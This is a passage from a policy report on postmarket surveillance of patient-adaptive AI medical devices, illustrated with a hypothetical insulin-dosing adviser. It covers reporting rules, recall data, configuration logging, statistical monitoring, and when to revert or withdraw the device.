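The experiments were simulations with a single task, and the paper does not represent FDA policy. X-rays also have a right answer that the tester can use to score any model, old or new, but for insulin doses the maker would have to use clinicians' judgements or the accuracy of glucose predictions.

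Retention is also a poor check for bio-creep. With the weights that Burgon and colleagues used, the original test data carry about 0.4% of the weight in the retention score after ten updates, so a ten-point loss on those data would lower the score by less than 0.05 points. They allow for other weights, but whichever weights are used, the maker should report the comparison with the original separately. Learning reveals bio-creep more readily. If the patients stay the same and each update lowers performance by one point, learning is −1 every time, and the maker can see the total loss by adding up the values.

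For personal models, the maker could calculate the measures for each patient, using the readings from one period as D_(V−1) and those from the next as D_V. Fourteen readings per period are too few to judge one patient's model, but an average over 10,000 patients would show whether the retraining procedure is getting better or worse. The maker should also individually review the patients whose models have the lowest scores for learning.

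## Watching the system after it reaches the market

Even a trial with several hundred patients can miss a severe harm that affects one person in a thousand. In later patients, the insulin adviser will also reach configurations that no trial participant had. The maker and regulators therefore have to keep watching it once it is on sale. They have several legal tools for this, but all of them rely on every copy of a product behaving alike.

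### Duties in the United States, Europe and Britain

In the United States, makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, along with malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). The maker normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent a substantial risk to public health. User error can also make an event reportable, so the maker can't ignore a case of severe low blood sugar just because the patient typed in a wrong reading.

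Hospitals have reporting duties too, but doctors' offices and patients do not. If people use the adviser at home under a family doctor's care, the FDA will probably learn of a severe low only if someone tells the maker.

Section 522 of the device statute lets the FDA order a maker to study a device already on sale if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The order generally lasts no more than three years unless the maker agrees to a longer study. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy institute, reports that the FDA considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. For devices that need premarket approval, the agency can also require a later study as a condition of approval. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which is not binding,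 recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release.

A product can stay on the market during a recall. For example, a software fix can count as a recall if the maker sends it out because the old version endangers patients. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

The EU routinely requires more of makers. They need a surveillance plan for every device, and they generally have to collect clinical data actively after release (*post-market clinical follow-up*), for example through a registry or a study. If the adviser is in class IIb or III, its maker must update a safety report at least once a year. Makers must report most serious incidents within 15 days, deaths and unexpected serious deterioration within ten, and serious threats to public health within two.

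EU makers also have to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents. This rule is useful for the adviser because mild lows may become more common before severe ones do. But the Medical Device Regulation does not require makers to look for increases within each configuration. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* notes that the regulation also does not specify how to study AI devices.

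Great Britain has had similar rules since 16 June 2025. Makers must have a surveillance plan and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Makers of higher-risk devices must also write periodic safety reports. Much medical software in Britain is still in the lowest risk class, and its makers write a simpler report less often.

### What reports and recalls have shown so far

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports in the FDA's event database between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, account for 594 of the reports. Many reports lack basic information:

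| Information | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The paper's own counts for the second row come to 65%, not 73%, which is still much worse than for other devices. For a patient-adaptive system, the missing dates matter most, because a maker that does not know when a low happened cannot tell which configuration the patient had at the time.

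The reports also have only three categories: malfunction, injury and death. Both deaths in the sample were of people who used the glucose meter, and both were reported as unrelated to the device. But a model that has slowly become less accurate for older patients has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. The American Hospital Association (AHA) wants the FDA to add fields for a model's stability and for differences between its training data and its current patients. European databases have similar gaps. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes researchers sorting reports by hand because the naming system for devices has no codes specific to AI.

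Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall after adjustment for other factors.

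In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 43 recalled devices among 903. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. But the rate was also higher for devices that combine software with hardware (12.1%) than for software alone (2.1%), so whether a device had a study explains only part of the difference in recall rates. Among recalled devices, the most commonly reported type of problem was with how people used the device.

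Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's event database and the safety notices of 18 European countries. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, they found no relevant entry in either source. Their search by name may have missed some entries. Even so, a regulator who relied on these sources would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

Neither study shows how many dangerous devices were never recalled. A maker that investigates every complaint may report more events and issue more recalls than a careless competitor. Babic and colleagues raise this possibility for the two products with the most reports.

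### Logging every configuration

Devices carry an identifying code so that hospitals and regulators can trace them. For software, the code can indicate the version, but each of 10,000 patients using the same version of the adviser may have a different personal model. The maker therefore has to give each configuration its own identifier and attach that identifier to every recommendation and every reported event.

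The log should identify the configuration that recommended the dose, which may no longer be the current one. If a patient has a low on Wednesday morning, the relevant dose is probably from Tuesday or earlier, and the model may have updated overnight.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. A personal model with 10,000 parameters takes up about 40 kilobytes. Saving 26 versions a year for each of 10,000 patients would take about 10 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

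The log is useful because an overall event rate can hide a dangerous configuration. Suppose 1% of the adviser's 10,000 patients would normally have a severe low in a year. In 200 of them (2%), the software has learned a configuration that raises the risk to 5%. The expected number of patients with a severe low is then

9,800 × 0.01 + 200 × 0.05 = 98 + 10 = 108

The overall rate is 1.08% instead of 1%. Even if every configuration were safe, chance alone would produce 108 or more such patients in more than one year in five, so nobody would investigate.

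With the log, an analyst can look at the 200 patients separately. Ten of them have had a severe low. At the normal risk of 1%, two would be expected, and the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 25,000.

In practice the analyst does not know beforehand which 200 patients to examine. If the maker sorts all 10,000 into 50 groups of 200 and investigates any group with at least five events, it will have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the adviser is safe everywhere. It can raise the threshold, but then it is more likely to miss the dangerous group:

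| Groups of 200 searched | Events needed for an alarm | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of catching the dangerous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 97% |
| 50 | 8 | 5% | 79% |
| 1,000 (overlapping) | 10 | At most 4% | 55% |

The maker should therefore choose a small number of groups in advance, based on what could plausibly go wrong. For the adviser, it might group patients by learned response to insulin, size of recent dose changes, number of updates and model version. If it grouped them only by age, the eight extra events could be spread across 50 groups and go unnoticed. An analyst who notices an odd pattern later can still follow it up, but should test it on new events, because a large enough dataset always contains some odd pattern.

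Waiting for severe events is also slow. If the dangerous group has ten a year, the eighth happens after roughly ten months. The maker needs to track warning signs that occur more often, such as glucose readings below 70 mg/dL.

### Ways to monitor

A *control chart* tracks a number over time and raises an alarm when it moves too far from its usual level. Suppose a group of 200 patients usually has 20 readings below 70 mg/dL a month. If these readings are independent, their standard deviation is about √20, or 4.5, so a simple chart with a limit of three standard deviations raises an alarm at 34. It would not raise an alarm if the count rose steadily to about 30.

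A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds up smaller excesses. To detect a rise from 20 to 30 quickly, each month the software adds the number of low readings to a running total and subtracts

(30 − 20) / ln(30/20) = 24.7

The total never goes below zero. Over three consecutive months with 29, 31 and 28 low readings, it rises to 4.3, 10.6 and then 13.9. An alarm set at 10 would go off in the second month, although no single month reached 34 low readings. Low readings tend to cluster in the same patients, so a real maker would have to use past data and simulations to set the alarm level.

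Some configurations have too few patients for their own chart. If two of 20 patients have a severe low, the observed rate is 10%, but it could easily be bad luck. A *hierarchical model* estimates each group's rate partly from its own data and partly from the other groups. In a simple version, the estimate is

(2 + number of events) / (200 + number of patients)

The 2 and the 200 mean that the model starts with a rate of 1% and gives it as much weight as data from 200 patients. The maker would work out this weight from how much the groups have differed so far. The estimated rate is then 4/220, or 1.8%, for the group of 20 and 12/400, or 3%, for the dangerous group of 200.

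Pooling prevents many false alarms, but it makes the dangerous group, whose true rate is 5%, look safer than it is. The maker can reduce this problem by acting on the probability that a group's rate is too high instead of on the estimate alone. In this example, the probability that the true rate exceeds 2% is about 36% for the small group and 89% for the large one.

*Re-benchmarking* means repeating the tests the device passed before approval. Lenz notes that US quality rules require makers to verify a device again after a design change, but performance can drift even without such a change. The Paragon Health Institute proposes reusing the original test cases, often at first and then less often if the results stay stable. Innolitics suggests re-benchmarking every night. This is cheap and could reveal that a supplier has changed a language model, but old cases can't show whether the adviser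 still suits today's patients. The maker would also have to test a sample of personal models, not only the shared starting model.

Clinicians can review a sample of real recommendations, which reflects current patients. Unsafe recommendations are so rare that a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain none, so reviewers should see extra cases that involve rare configurations, follow large dose changes or fall near the limits. They should also see some ordinary cases, because unsafe recommendations may occur where the maker did not expect them.

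*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes borrowing risk measures from finance. One is *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Suppose 95% of the adviser's patients spend five minutes a day below 54 mg/dL, and the worst 5% spend an hour. If that hour becomes two hours, the average over all patients rises only from 7.75 to 10.75 minutes, but the conditional value at risk doubles.

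Another measure, *regret*, adds up how much worse each decision was than the best one in hindsight:

R(T) = Σ [ℓ(aₜ) − ℓ(aₜ*)]

Here aₜ is the dose at decision t, aₜ* is the dose that would have turned out best, ℓ is the resulting harm, and the sum runs over all T decisions. Regret would reveal an adviser that kept a patient slightly underdosed for a year, even if no single dose looked wrong. Regret is hard to measure because nobody observes what another dose would have done. The best dose in hindsight may also depend on a dinner the patient skipped without telling anyone, so some regret is unavoidable.

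Chakraborty illustrates the approach with a simulated risk model over 12 months. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, stays at about 0.83, but the error in its predicted probabilities rises from 0.02 to 0.12, and the conditional value at risk from 0.08 to 0.28. Both cross their safety thresholds by month six. When that happens, Chakraborty would have clinicians review more outputs or suspend the recommendations. The example is simplified, but its warning about AUC is useful, because a model can rank patients well while overstating everyone's risk.

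### When successful prevention distorts the data

A system that prevents harm changes the data its maker uses to judge it. Suppose the adviser correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% chance of a low on their current dose. It reduces the doses, and only 50 patients have a low instead of the expected 200. In a monitoring program that compares predictions with outcomes, the predicted risk will appear four times too high.

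If the adviser then retrains on these data without accounting for the dose reductions, it may learn that such patients rarely have lows. It would then stop reducing their doses, and the 200 lows would return.

The software should save two predictions, one for the patient's current dose and one for the dose it recommends. If the patient takes the recommended dose, monitors can compare the prediction for that dose with what happened. To check the other prediction, they need patients who stayed on their current dose, but it would be unethical to leave people at high risk on that dose just to collect data. When clinicians would accept either 14 or 16 units, the software could choose between them at random, so that monitors can compare the results safely. Monitors can also compare results with those from similar clinics that do not yet have the software.

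Patients who leave also distort the adviser's record. Someone may delete the app after a frightening low, and if the maker counts only current users, the record will improve each time this happens. The maker should follow people for perhaps 90 days after they stop and find out why they left.

### When to narrow, revert or withdraw

As with the gates before approval, the maker should decide in advance how it will respond to bad news. The figures in this table are only examples.

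| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One patient has a severe low | A clinician takes over the dosing, and the maker reviews the log within a day |
| A configuration group of 200 reaches eight severe lows in a year, or its CUSUM chart raises an alarm | Narrow the envelope for that group, for example with a lower cap, and stop its models from learning |
| A shared update fails re-benchmarking, or lows increase after its release | Return everyone to the last version that passed |
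| Any recommendation breaks the envelope | Suspend all copies within an hour |
| Outcomes are missing for more than 5% of patients | Accept no new patients until the gap closes |
| Severe lows remain more common than in usual care after a correction, or the maker cannot find the cause within 30 days | Withdraw the adviser |

The rule about missing outcomes is important because a maker could otherwise avoid alarms by collecting less information.

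Going back to an earlier version is harder for a patient-adaptive system than for ordinary software. A personal model from June may recommend too much insulin for someone who has lost 10 kg since then. After going back to an earlier version, the software should start from the patient's current dose, check that it is within current limits, and let a clinician approve the next step.

Withdrawing the adviser can also hurt people, since patients still need insulin on the evening it shuts down. The maker needs enough clinicians on call to give each patient an interim dose, and should work out how many before launch. If 10,000 patients need ten minutes each, the total is about 1,700 hours of work.

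### Less evidence before approval in return for more afterwards

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about generative devices if makers monitor them more closely. Innolitics, which quotes the sentence, considers it the most important one in the paper. It argues that a study before approval examines one version in one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring, it says, covers the patients who use the device and can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics would profit from such a change, but its argument doesn't depend on that.

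The Paragon Health Institute also argues that review before approval is not enough, because some AI systems prove unpredictable only after release. It warns that excessive regulation could delay lifesaving products. It would leave predictable or low-risk devices to existing safety processes and concentrate on those that are both unpredictable and potentially harmful. Under its proposal, hospitals using the same device would send summary results to a shared registry without disclosing individual patients' records.

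The argument for monitoring after approval is stronger for a patient-adaptive system than for most devices, because studies done before approval cannot test a configuration that first appears two years later.

The main argument against the trade is that monitoring finds harm only after it has happened. Suppose the adviser causes five extra severe lows per 100 patients a year. With 10,000 users, that is about 42 a month, for a total of 125 if the maker takes three months to notice and respond. A one-year trial with 300 people on the adviser would cause about 15, though it might be too small to prove the increase.

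The trade also relies on a reporting system in which Babic and colleagues found that reports often lack even the date of the event. Makers have mixed incentives to improve it. The Paragon Health Institute expects them to take part voluntarily because they fear lawsuits and damage to their reputations. But the same fear could discourage a company from looking for problems it would then have to report.

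It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices, it received more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarised. The industry group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements. Another lobbying group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, conceded that self-updating models might need special monitoring. Hospitals and surgeons wanted monitoring but considered it the manufacturers' job, and the American Hospital Association pointed out that some rural hospitals lack the staff for it. Patients wanted better reporting, including of harms that rarely appear in official figures, such as extra appointments and distress.

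Many AI devices may already have so little evidence behind them before approval that there is little left to give up. One review is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Lenz adds that the FDA has previously suggested, in guidance on higher-risk and novel devices, that data collected after approval could settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but that it has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

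Drug regulators have made a similar trade since 1992. Under *accelerated approval*, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it probably works, such as shrinking tumours. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials. This has given some patients, including people with HIV, effective drugs years earlier.

The confirmatory trials often come late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them.

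Withdrawing a drug can take years even after a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress made it easier for the FDA to withdraw such drugs and allowed the agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

A similar trade for medical AI would be enforceable only under strict conditions:

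- The confirmatory study has enrolled its first patients before sales begin, and it includes a comparison group.
- The authorisation expires on a fixed date unless the maker submits the results. Lee and colleagues suggest such time-limited clearances. The maker, and not the regulator, then loses from a delay.
- Only a limited number of patients, say 1,000, may use the device until interim results are in.
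- An independent organisation receives the configuration logs, the number of users and all reported events, and the regulator can inspect them.
- The authorisation itself contains the triggers for narrowing, reverting and withdrawing, and the maker sets aside money to move patients to other care.

The FDA probably could not impose all of this today. Automatic expiry, in particular, would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

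Even with these conditions, the trade should cover only some kinds of uncertainty. The adviser's maker could reasonably wait until after approval to find out whether personal dosing lowers HbA1c by 0.2 or 0.4 percentage points, since a patient who gains less than hoped can return to ordinary care. But it should establish before approval whether the adviser causes severe lows more often than a doctor does, because otherwise any increase would be discovered only after patients had been harmed.
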